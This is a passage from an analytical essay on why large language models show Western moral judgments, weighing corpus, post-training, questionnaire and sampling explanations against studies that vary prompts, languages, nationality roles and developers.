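In its strongest form, this explanation says that post-training could give a Western outlook even to a model whose corpus represented humanity perfectly. In a common method, the developer scores possible replies and trains the model to produce high-scoring ones, with a penalty for straying too far from the base model. If a model can either approve or disapprove of a practice, the best solution to this problem is

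new odds of approving = old odds × exp((score for approving − score for disapproving) / β)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the base model approves 29% of the time, which is odds of about 0.41. If the approving reply scores higher by 3β, the odds rise about twentyfold to 8.2, and the assistant approves 89% of the time.

Raters might prefer replies that don't scold the user, whatever they think of the practice itself. A model that avoids scolding people about divorce will give judgments closer to Sweden's than to India's. But Eriksson and colleagues found that recent models are stricter than people about everyday behavior, which this preference would not produce, so reluctance to scold can't be the full explanation.

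Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by David Rozado in which assistants gave left-leaning answers to political questionnaires, while base models scored closer to neutral. That suggests post-training has a large effect. But a base model that answered at random would also score near neutral, so the base models' scores may only mean that they handle questionnaires badly.

### The questionnaires create the appearance

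Survey answers reveal a respondent's views only if the respondent has them. Suppose a model has none and answers 5 to every question on a scale from 1 to 10. On homosexuality, it will be closer to a country where people average 6 than to one where they average 2. A researcher who compares it with both countries could wrongly conclude that it holds the values of the more tolerant one.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* takes this argument furthest, attributing the Western lean on the Inglehart–Welzel map mainly to how researchers have used the survey. They ask models ten questions in English and condense the answers into two dimensions that were designed for human answers. The paper mentions that a model post-trained on Arabic text did not move toward Arab values on the map, although the corpus explanation would seem to predict that it would.

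This result supports the questionnaire explanation less than it seems to. A modest amount of Arabic training may improve a model's Arabic without outweighing the values it learned in pretraining, or the Arabic text may contain little that is relevant to the ten questions. The questionnaire explanation must also account for Western-looking results from very different tasks. The GPT model that Atari and colleagues tested made the pairing typical of WEIRD societies, matching hair with a beard rather than with shampoo. A habit of choosing the middle of a scale would not produce that result. The more modest claim that questionnaires exaggerate or misplace a real Western skew is much easier to defend.

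### Any learner takes on the morality of its sample

The remaining explanation could hold even if nothing went wrong in post-training or measurement. Suppose 80% of people in community A approve of a practice, compared with 20% in community B. Community A writes 90% of the text that mentions the practice, B writes the other 10%, and each community's text reflects its people's opinions.

A program that predicts text sees 10,000 passages. Of A's 9,000, 7,200 approve, and of B's 1,000, 200 approve. If nothing tells the program who wrote the next passage, the probability that it approves is

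0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Pretraining pushes the program toward exactly this answer. If it gives approval a probability of *q*, its average error, measured as in the first section's formula for pretraining, is

−0.74 log *q* − 0.26 log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* = 0.74.

Now suppose that B makes up 85% of humanity. Worldwide approval is then

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

or 29%. A program that gave this answer would represent humanity correctly but predict the text much worse, with an average error of 1.01 instead of 0.57 (using natural logarithms). The 74% answer is 6 points from A's opinion, 54 from B's and 45 from the world's. This is the pattern that Atari and colleagues found on a much larger scale, a model closest to one kind of population without matching any.

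In practice, the people who write aren't a representative sample of their community. If A's opponents of the practice write about it twice as often as its supporters, only 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or 67%, of A's text about it will come from supporters. A model would then learn the moral views of the people who write, which could differ from those of the rest of the community.

### What happens when the prompt names B

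Although its default answer is 74%, the program can use what it learned from B's 1,000 passages to answer 20% when a prompt makes clear that the writer is from B. This requires enough text from B and a way to identify that text as B's.

The web may meet the second condition better than the figures on web addresses suggest, because a model can also use place names, dialect and subject matter. But text about B may come from A. Suppose visitors from A write as many passages about B's customs as B's own people do, and half of the visitors' passages wrongly say that people in B approve. A program that can't tell the visitors' passages from the locals' will answer 35% when the prompt names B.

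Scarce text is a separate problem. Someone who has heard from only a few members of a community may reasonably assume that the rest resemble people elsewhere. Statisticians do something similar when they combine a group's own average with the average of the whole pool:

estimate = *w* × group average + (1 − *w*) × pool average, with *w* = *n* / (*n* + 150)

where *n* is the number of examples from the group. Suppose there are 450 examples from A and 50 from B. A's weight is 450/600 = 0.75, and B's is 50/200 = 0.25, so the estimates are

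A: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 74% = 78.5%

B: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 74% = 60.5%

The communities differ by 60 points but seem to differ by only 18. These numbers aren't fitted to any real system, but they illustrate how scarce data could produce compression like that in Eriksson and colleagues' results.

With a hundred times as much text from each community, the same formula gives about 80% for A and 21.6% for B, which is nearly right. The default answer would still be 74%, because A would still write 90% of the text. So more text in the same proportions can improve a model's knowledge of other societies without changing its default.

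The size of the effect also depends on the constant, 150. In the statistical version, the constant is the variance of individual answers within a group divided by the variance of the groups' true averages. When individual answers vary as much as those in A and B, using 150 amounts to assuming that communities differ by only about 3 percentage points. A learner whose earlier data showed large moral differences between societies should use a constant closer to 2, and would estimate about 22% for B from the same 50 examples. Strong compression therefore requires both scarce data and an assumption, right or wrong, that societies are much alike.

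Real models seem to need text from the society in question. Takase and Honda compared models with different amounts of Japanese training and found that scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computing spent on Japanese text, so each doubling raised scores by about the same amount. The questions tested cultural knowledge rather than moral judgment, and the models differed in other ways, so the result supports the idea that scarce text contributes to the skew but doesn't confirm the formula.

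### From a majority to near unanimity

If a model gives approval a probability of 74% and the program running it always picks the likeliest answer, it will approve every time. Its answers will then leave out the views of the quarter of writers in the training text who didn't approve.

Most programs choose their answers with some randomness, which developers control with a number called temperature. With two possible answers, a temperature of *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. The odds here are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 the program approves 89% of the time, and at 0.2, 99.5%. Post-training can have a similar effect if it consistently rewards the reply that most raters prefer.

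When a program always gives the most likely answer, pooling can reverse a community's verdict. The pooled estimate for B was 60.5%, so the program will answer that people in B approve, although four in five do not.

Czolgowski and Iyasele describe evidence for both parts of this process. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the apparent agreement between models and human populations came from models matching the majority's answer without capturing how much people disagree. Another group found that models could often accurately describe the spread of opinion in a population but failed to reproduce it when answering as individual members.

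### Three senses of "inevitable"

People who call the skew inevitable may mean that a model must learn the morality of some sample of people. This is close to true, because every corpus comes from some people and not others, and a model has to assign probabilities to its answers. Even a corpus that represented the world's population in exact proportion would give a default of 29% in the example, 51 points away from the opinion in A. Developers can train a model to refuse moral questions, or to describe the disagreement instead of taking a side, but its underlying predictions would still reflect its sample.

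They may instead mean that a model must absorb the morality of WEIRD populations in particular. Learning from examples doesn't imply this. If B wrote 90% of the text and A wrote 10%, the default would be 26%. An anthropologist who studies Indonesia argues in The Jakarta Post that the Western worldview of chatbots "isn't a mistake" but the result of making knowledge for profit. Translating the answers of a model trained mostly on English is cheaper than building a model for each society. If this is right, the WEIRD skew is likely under present economic conditions, but a different industry could produce a different skew.

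Correcting the shares afterward is possible but difficult. To get from 74% to 29% in the example, a developer would have to count each passage from B 51 times as heavily as each passage from A. With very little text from B, this would magnify the opinions of the few people there who write. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that a third of the language-country combinations they studied drew more than half of their documents from a single website, and some drew all of them from one, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. Giving such a site more weight would not bring a model closer to the views of the people in that country.

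The strongest meaning, that a model trained mostly on Western text cannot represent anyone else's morality, doesn't follow. In the example, a program with a default of 74% can still answer 20% when asked about B. Al Ghussin and colleagues also found at least some text from every world region on each of the 14 cultural topics they examined, though their topic labels often differed from those of human judges.

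But a model can describe a norm without using it. The writer in The Jakarta Post asked three chatbots about *malu*, an Indonesian word often translated as "shame" that also covers awareness of one's place among other people. The chatbots mentioned this social side when asked to define the word, but when it merely came up in a story, they treated it as a private feeling to manage by building confidence.

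### A child also learns from a local sample

Children, like language models, learn from an unrepresentative sample of humanity. A Hadza child comes to share food more like Hadza adults, and a child in Berlin comes to share as Germans do, yet people don't usually call either child's morality an artifact of their data. If any learner takes on the morality of those it learns from, it may seem unfair to call this a defect only in models.

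The comparison with a child accurately describes how a language model learns norms, but it is less helpful for judging whether those norms fit the model's circumstances. A child mostly learns from people she will go on living with, so the norms she picks up are usually the ones she needs. A chatbot answers people in Jakarta who contributed almost nothing to its training text, so the norms it learned may not suit them.

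A child also learns as a member of a community, while a model learns from many communities at once and belongs to none. The 74% answer isn't the norm in either A or B. A child with one parent from each would more likely learn which rule applies with each side of the family than settle on an average. A model can learn to switch in the same way, but only if something in the prompt indicates which community's rule applies.

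A model also misses rules that nobody writes down, which children can learn by watching how people behave. Developers choose a model's whole corpus, while parents control only part of what a child sees.

Whether the lean counts as an artifact therefore depends on what someone takes the answer to represent. The 74% figure is correct as a prediction of the next passage in the text, but 45 points off as an estimate of what humanity thinks. As a moral opinion, it arose in the same kind of way as most people's opinions, but that doesn't settle whether it is a good one.

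### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies something about what should happen when researchers change one part of the process and leave the rest alone.

| Explanation | Change the prompt | Change the developer | Change the post-training | Change the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus over-represents some societies | Rewording leaves the default Western; naming a society helps if the corpus has enough text from it | Little change if both developers use similar web text | The base model already leans Western, and the lean survives new post-training | The default moves toward whoever writes more of the new text |
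| Post-training imposes chosen values | The default stays Western, though a role may get around the training | The default changes if the raters or guidelines differ | The lean appears or grows in post-training, and different raters can reverse it | Little change if the same post-training follows |
| The questionnaires create the appearance | The lean shrinks, vanishes or reverses with new wording, scales or tasks | The same questionnaire gives most models a similar lean | The lean changes only as far as the model handles questionnaires differently | No consistent movement toward the new text's authors |
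| Any learner takes on the morality of its sample | The default follows cues about who is speaking; naming a society recovers its norms if the model has learned them | No change unless the sample changes | The default moves toward whoever supplied the dialogues and ratings | The default follows the new sample, even if it comes from no living society |

The corpus explanation and the claim about any learner make mostly the same predictions, because the first concerns whose morality a model has picked up and the second concerns why it picked up anyone's. The claim about any learner also predicts that no choice of text will produce a model without a moral lean. It would be weakened if models trained on very different corpora kept arriving at the same default, even without post-training.

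Some of the changes in the table can affect more than one thing at once. Writing a prompt in Japanese, for example, signals that the speaker is Japanese, but it may also make the model less capable. Haslett and colleagues mention an earlier finding that several models rated purity higher in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese, the opposite of what one would expect if each language brought out its speakers' values.

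Comparing models from different developers has a similar problem, because two companies in different countries may use the same web pages, hire similar raters, or train on text that another company's model wrote. If their models lean the same way, any of these could be the cause. The best way to separate the explanations would be to retrain a model on a different corpus and test it before and after post-training.

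## Asking the same model in other words, languages and roles

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to test these explanations, because researchers can do it without access to a model's training. If the questionnaire explanation is right, new wording should weaken or reverse the Western lean.

### Thirty wordings of ten questions

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad asked twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They introduced each question with thirty prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen", with three tones. The standard tone only introduces the question, the friendly tone invites the model to share its thoughts, and the "combative" tone asks for a direct and decisive answer. They also repeated one prompt ten times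 with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of a model's word choice.

This gives two spreads for each model and question, both measured as standard deviations. Nguyen and Ahmad compare their sum with how much the models differ from one another:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed spread + wording spread) / spread between models

Suppose a model's rating of abortion has a spread of 0.3 points when only the seed changes and 0.9 points when the wording changes, and the models' average ratings have a spread of 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. By their standard, a ratio above 1 means the answer is too unstable to distinguish that model from the others.

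The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases with enough answers to calculate it, and above 2 in 14. Larger models weren't always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on only two. Changing just the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. A 2.4-unit move is nearly half the distance between the two models furthest apart on the horizontal axis, which runs from survival to self-expression values.

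Yet all ten models with a position on the map were in its self-expression half. The 88 countries average 0.38 on that axis under the map's formula, while the lowest model scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 3.66. Rewording did not remove the lean, since the friendly and combative tones on average pushed models further toward self-expression and secular values. The models differed much more on the other axis, ranging from −1.7 (traditional) to 4.0 (secular).

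### What the ratio can hide

The bottom half of the ratio causes a problem. If all twelve models had learned the same Swedish views, the spread between them would be close to zero, and even tiny fluctuations would produce an enormous ratio. The measure would then call the models noisy because they agreed. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, shows the effect on a modest scale:

| Model and question | Seed spread | Wording spread | Spread between models | Ratio |
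|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B on homosexuality | 1.95 | 1.54 | 2.16 | 1.62 |
| Yi-6B on abortion | 1.48 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on homosexuality | 0.00 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |

Yi-6B answered more consistently about abortion than about homosexuality, but its abortion answers scored worse because the models differed less from one another on abortion. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio looks good, but its rating of homosexuality under the first prompt changed under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Claude's ratio is also a lower bound, because Nguyen and Ahmad had no seed to vary and its seed spread is therefore zero.

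Comparing a model's fluctuations with the spread between countries helps show which countries it resembles. If the countries' average ratings of abortion had a spread of 2 points, the fluctuations in the first example would be 60% of that, and the model's answers could still separate permissive countries from strict ones.

Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately add the two spreads to get an upper limit on the noise. If seed and wording affect answers independently, their combined spread is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or about 0.95, which would bring the example below the threshold. The ratio also describes a single answer, and an average over many wordings varies less. If the thirty prompts were like random draws, wording would add an error of only 0.9/√30, or about 0.16 points, to their average. Averaging doesn't help a researcher who uses one tone throughout, because the tone then affects every answer.

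The study therefore undermines claims about a model's exact position, such as that one model is closest to Denmark and another to Canada. It doesn't undermine claims about the general direction, but Galton's problem applies to models as well as societies, so the ten models provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Three are versions of Qwen2.5, two come from OpenAI, and most were probably trained on many of the same web pages.

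Six of the ten descriptions in the prompts asked for an average or typical person, and the average person is not WEIRD. A model that followed them accurately would have given answers near the middle of the world's population, so part of the lean may be a poor estimate of humanity rather than a default answer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time they answered, whereas a country could average 10 only if everyone in it did the same. A habit of choosing the middle of the scale therefore can't explain the lean alone.

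### When a model refuses to answer

The other two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the required questions. Llama-3.1-8B would not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, would not answer the question about national pride.

The report that Arabic training failed to move AceGPT toward Arab values is weak evidence about the effect of the training text, because the model's position depends on missing and unstable answers. To place the model at all, Nguyen and Ahmad had to substitute the midpoint of the scale for its missing answer on national pride. That put it near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, a placement they present only as an illustration. The model also rated abortion under just nine of the thirty prompts, and those ratings ranged across most of the scale.

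Refusals are harder to deal with than ordinary missing data because they are concentrated on particular questions. Developers train models to be careful about contested subjects, and countries differ greatly on some of those subjects. If a model would answer like Swedes about homosexuality and like Nigerians about everything else, but refuses the question about homosexuality, averaging its other answers will make it look Nigerian. Recording its refusals as a constant answer will make it look perfectly reliable on that question.

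Rewording a question to get around a refusal can make the answers less reliable. AceGPT had refused some versions of the survey's question about how important God is in the respondent's life, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the original wording, the median fell to 0.95. A paraphrase also means that the model's answers can't be compared directly with those of people, who answered the original question.

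### Changes in format that exceed national differences

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of question format with the differences between countries, a benchmark that doesn't shrink when models agree. They gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied whether the options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

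This is stronger evidence of unreliability than the noise-to-signal ratio. It would be stronger still if the researchers had measured how much the same changes shift people's answers, since survey designers have long known that the format of a scale affects those too.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose which of two groups to save. Khan and colleagues also found that it favored some countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. The neutral answer isn't necessarily more truthful, because a prejudiced person might choose it too, and a forced choice might expose the prejudice. But a researcher who ran only one version would have reported either clear favoritism or none.

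A model that resembles a country's people on one set of questions could be quite unlike them on others. For example, it could match Swedes on the ten map questions but not on other moral questions. Khan and colleagues sorted countries into groups using six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Groups based on only one or two of these dimensions matched the groups based on all six barely better than chance, whether the scores came from people or from models that answered for each country.

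### Asking in the survey's own languages

Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English and suggested that the English questionnaire might have caused the Western lean. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested GPT-4o-mini in the languages that survey interviewers had used. They asked it about 13 acts, from divorce and casual sex to tax evasion and the death penalty, using the official wording in each language. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of survey interviews.

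The model's answers varied by language, but not in a way that reproduced national differences. They matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. For homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the answers stayed near those of people in WEIRD countries whichever language Vicario and colleagues used. People in WEIRD countries accept these acts more, so the model was more accepting than people elsewhere. (One sentence in the paper calls it more restrictive there, but that conflicts with the rest of the analysis.)

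A Western lean therefore appeared even without English questions or the two-axis map, which is evidence against the strongest version of the questionnaire explanation. But the lean did not extend to every subject. The model condemned bribery, tax evasion, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost completely in every language, more strictly than people do in most countries. People's average ratings include a minority who see little wrong with dodging a fare, and the model's answers did not reflect that minority. People everywhere mostly rejected political violence, but the model's answers varied widely between languages, perhaps because it interpreted the phrase as covering different kinds of act.

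The method could not have reproduced every national difference, because language is a poor proxy for country. Interviewers used Arabic in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, so the model's answers are the same for all seven. In Nigeria, 55% of interviews were in English, so the model's Nigerian score comes mostly from its English answers. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. The newer models that Eriksson and colleagues tested estimated everyday norms slightly better in local languages, though they were predicting people's ratings rather than giving their own.

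### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and they can reason in a different language from the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) used this to test separately whether the language of the question and the language of the reasoning change the verdict. They collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. They translated each set into the other language, then had nine models reason about every dilemma in English and in Chinese.

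In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when asked in English but sided with them when asked in Chinese.

The language a model reasoned in affected how often it blamed the writer more than the language of the dilemma did. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of writers a model blamed by an average of 7.16 percentage points, while changing the dilemma's language shifted it by 3.46 points. The shifts were similar on the Chinese dilemmas, at 6.88 and 3.34 points.

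On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language and changing the dilemma's language reversed roughly equal numbers of verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language reversed clearly more for four of the nine models. The figures above therefore don't mean that the reasoning language reversed twice as many verdicts. Its effect probably looks larger there because it mostly pushes verdicts in one direction, whereas changing the dilemma's language pushes some each way, and those shifts partly cancel.

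Models tended to be more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English, but this didn't clearly bring them closer to Chinese morality. On the Chinese dilemmas, Chinese annotators blamed the writer half the time. All the models already did so less often, and greater leniency took most of them further from the annotators. The annotators' rate may partly reflect how Li and colleagues selected and rewrote the dilemmas, so it isn't a measure of how severe Chinese people are.

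To see whether the models' priorities had also changed, the researchers estimated how strongly concerns such as care, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking of these concerns stayed much the same across the four combinations of languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models therefore seem to have applied similar priorities with different severity.

It is less certain that language itself was responsible. The instruction for Chinese reasoning could include a sentence telling the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which suggests an identity as well as a language. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effects shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and some models kept reasoning in Chinese after being told to use English. On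 the Chinese set, the reasoning language still had 1.62 times the effect of the dilemma's language among models that followed the instructions well.

### When it isn't clear how well institutions work

Writing in a language might reflect its speakers' moral experience on some subjects but not others. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) examines acts whose acceptability may depend on how well institutions work. For example, where officials routinely withhold permits until paid, people may write about paying as a sensible way to get by. A model trained on such writing might judge these payments less harshly when asked in that language.

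In the first study, six models rated acts in nine languages, including Danish, Hindi and Bengali. The questions openly mentioned the institutional problem, such as an informal payment to an official. The study found no sign of the expected pattern. The second study, from May 2026, compared scenarios that stated an institution had failed, matched versions that left this unclear, and scenarios about private matters such as deceiving a friend.

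The models' ratings differed most between languages when the scenario left the institution's condition unclear. Powdthavee suggests that explicit mention of corruption triggers a uniform response learned in post-training, and that ratings differ more between languages when the scenario is vaguer. Ratings varied significantly more between languages in the unclear scenarios than in the private ones (*p* = 0.007), but lies to friends and payments to officials could differ in this way for many reasons unrelated to institutions. The planned comparison between the unclear and explicit scenarios is the better test because the matched versions share a subject, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086).

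The differences were also small. For the unclear scenario on which languages differed most, the standard deviation across languages was 0.34 on a five-point scale. Differences between languages correlated only weakly with differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom (0.16, not statistically significant). When Powdthavee left out Chinese after seeing the results, the correlation rose to 0.52. Political moderation in a Chinese-made model is one argument for treating Chinese separately, but removing the language that fits worst usually strengthens a correlation. Powdthavee therefore treats this result as a hypothesis for a new study to test. Hindi also fits this hypothesis poorly, because it drew the most permissive ratings even though Bengali speakers live with weaker institutions by the study's measures.

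### What naming a nationality changes

Naming a nationality is a more direct cue than changing the language, and it can distinguish Egyptians from Moroccans, who both speak Arabic. As in the earlier example of communities A and B, it directs the model to what it has learned about one society. But a nationality doesn't specify which member of that society to imagine, and a young woman in Lagos may disagree with an old man in a northern Nigerian village.

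Khan and colleagues tested such instructions on the questions from 15 countries. With a widely used kind of prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and those of people was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. People in a randomly chosen other country would therefore have been a much better guide to Nigerian opinion than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. Part of the gap arises because the model chose one of four options, while the human figures summarize many people's answers. A second prompt, which a program had optimized using example questions and people's answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94.

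*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale, and far from the survey values. Eriksson and colleagues' results show similar compression. Naming a nationality also had little effect in Haslett and colleagues' tests, even when they gave Chinese-made models a Chinese identity.

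The same problem appears when there are no options to choose from. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had people from 14 countries and language groups write the morals of 14 stories, then asked models to do the same while playing native speakers from those places. Readers liked the models' morals, but these varied less between cultures than people's did and kept to a narrower range of widely shared values. People's morals differed only slightly between cultures. Two people who wrote in different languages averaged about 0.42 on a similarity scale, and two who shared a language averaged only 0.011 higher. The models may have missed the variety among individuals more than any large difference between cultures.

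Roles can also exaggerate differences between countries if a model always gives the most likely answer. Suppose 55% of people in one country approve of an act and 45% in another do. Even if the model's estimates of both figures are exact, it will answer "approve" whenever it plays someone from the first country and "disapprove" whenever it plays someone from the second, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Asking the model for the percentage who approve would avoid this.

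A model may therefore underestimate most national differences while exaggerating the few that people write about most, as Jeripity Venkata suspected of advice to Japanese users. To tell knowledge from stereotype, researchers need to check whether the model gets the variation within a country right and whether it is accurate about norms the country isn't famous for.

### Whether the model holds other moralities

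Models hold other moralities in the weak sense that they contain information about what people elsewhere approve of, and a prompt can bring some of it out. GPT-5.4's answers came closer to national opinion when Wedgwood and colleagues asked it to predict how people would answer, and the models in Eriksson and colleagues' study had a fair amount of information about where people accept kissing in public.

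A model would hold a morality in a stronger sense if, once prompted, it consistently applied a second set of judgments. Those judgments should stay the same when the prompt is reworded, extend to cases the prompt doesn't mention, and resemble those of real people in the society concerned. The evidence that models do this is poor. The models that Li and colleagues tested seemed to apply the same standards more mildly in Chinese rather than switch to different ones.

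In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in 13 models and six languages. One of their tests used dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, so a model that adopted local norms could have done equally well in all six. On a score where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' weaker Arabic and Hindi could explain much of that gap without any difference in morality.

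The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the explanations of their best performer, and reasoning about consequences was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. An expert checked only 40 of these classifications, all in English or Hindi. The models' decisions did not consistently match the moral values of each language's speakers. For Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the moral foundations reliably predicted what the models chose.

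Still, a model may contain moral information that a prompt fails to bring out. Alizadeh and colleagues found such information in base models after direct questions had missed it, and the optimized prompt in Khan and colleagues' study worked much better than the ordinary one. But that prompt included answers from real people, so it may have taught the model something new instead of bringing out what was already there. Researchers could check by giving a model a few of a society's judgments about family life, testing it on that society's judgments about money or religion, and then repeating the test with an invented society. If the examples helped only with the real society, the model must have used something it learned in training.

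## Changing who trains the model and on what

Rewording a prompt leaves the model unchanged. To find out where the Western lean comes from, researchers can also compare models from different developers, train an existing model further, or train a new one on different text. Training a new model is the most expensive, so most of the evidence comes from the other two methods.

### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

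The Chinese government requires models made in China to embed "socialist core values". If such directives, or the outlook of a company's staff, determined a model's moral judgments, Chinese-made models should answer moral questions more like Chinese people do.

Haslett and colleagues tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4. The models rated the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 and 19 acts from the World Values Survey. The researchers asked in both English and Chinese, and told the model it was Chinese, said it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They repeated each version 20 times and averaged the ratings. They compared these averages with MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and with World Values Survey answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

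To keep rating habits out of the comparison, they subtracted each respondent's average rating from all of that respondent's ratings and divided the results by their spread. They then compared each model's adjusted ratings, *a*, with each person's, *b*:

similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²)

After the adjustment, this is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings. It is 1 if the model and the person rank and space the acts identically, even if one is more lenient about every act.

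Every model that could be scored was closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey, the models' average similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was about 0.315 for American-made models and about 0.285 for Chinese-made ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.175, and the developer's country had no detectable effect on it when the prompt named no nationality.

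Changing the prompt did more. On the World Values Survey, a model was on average 0.042 more similar to people when it answered in their language, and 0.038 more similar when it had their nationality. Each change from American to Chinese brings the model closer to Chinese respondents and takes it further from Americans, so the gap between them shrinks by about twice these amounts. Switching from English questions and an American identity to Chinese questions and a Chinese identity should therefore narrow the gap by about

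2 × (0.042 + 0.038) = 0.16

If the average gap was again about 0.30, the gap would have been about 0.38 with the American prompts and 0.22 with the Chinese ones. The two changes together have a larger effect than would be expected from either figure alone, but they still leave the models closer to Americans. On the MFQ-2, both effects were less than half as large.

### Which questions separate the two countries

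Haslett and colleagues then left out parts of each questionnaire and recalculated the similarities. Leaving out the six statements about care closed about a third of the gap on the MFQ-2. Americans and the models rated those statements higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Leaving out the statements about authority or loyalty widened the gap, so the models' resemblance to Americans did not come from their answers to those statements.

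No single act accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap on the World Values Survey. Homosexuality contributed most, followed by corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits illegally. Chinese respondents were less accepting than Americans of homosexuality and casual sex, but more accepting of corporal punishment and illegal benefit claims. The models' resemblance to Americans therefore extends beyond sexual morality, and it doesn't come from the models being more permissive about everything.

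The MFQ-2 result has an odd feature. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This can happen if Chinese respondents differ more from one another. Suppose people in both countries share one underlying pattern of ratings, with a spread of 1, and that individuals depart from it at random, with a spread of 2 in the United States and 3 in China. The correlation between the shared pattern and an individual's answers would then be

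United States: 1/√(1 + 2²) ≈ 0.45

China: 1/√(1 + 3²) ≈ 0.32

A model that had learned the shared pattern perfectly would seem 0.13 closer to Americans, even though the two countries had the same values on average. Part of the observed gap of 0.175 could have arisen this way, but not all of it, because Haslett and colleagues found a substantially larger gap for each of the 20 models than for the average Chinese answers. On the World Values Survey, the average Chinese answers were closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect, which makes that survey better evidence of an American lean.

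### Shared text, borrowed answers and similar post-training

Chinese and American models may give only slightly different answers because they are trained on similar text. Takase and Honda estimate that even Qwen 3, a Chinese model, was trained mostly on English.

Some developers may also have trained their models on the output of other companies' models, a technique called distillation that can produce a smaller, cheaper model with competitive performance. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT models, and DeepSeek's model has reportedly generated responses identifying it as GPT-4. A model trained this way could also reproduce the original model's moral judgments. Distillation can explain how a Western skew spreads from one company's models to another's, but not how the original model acquired it.

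A third possibility is that the models had similar post-training. Haslett and colleagues point out that the usual aim of making models harmless is close to what the MFQ-2 calls care. This would explain why the models rated care so highly, whichever country they came from. It is less clear how it would explain their judgments about casual sex. Companies may also have followed the Chinese directive mainly on political subjects, which the 19 acts hardly cover.

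According to Haslett and colleagues, an earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2024) did find that two Chinese models expressed collectivist values while two American models expressed individualist ones. Its only human participants were 30 Chinese university students, so it could not show which country's population each model resembled.

The newer results count strongly against the idea that a company's nationality determines its models' morality. They help much less in choosing among the other explanations, because all 20 models had been through both pretraining and post-training. The questionnaire explanation also predicts that models from different developers will lean similarly on the same questions. Testing the base versions of the Chinese models would show whether they already rated care so highly before harmlessness training.

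### Example dialogues and preference ratings

Developers usually post-train a model first on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then on raters' preferences (preference training). In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through both steps to see when their stances on contested subjects changed.

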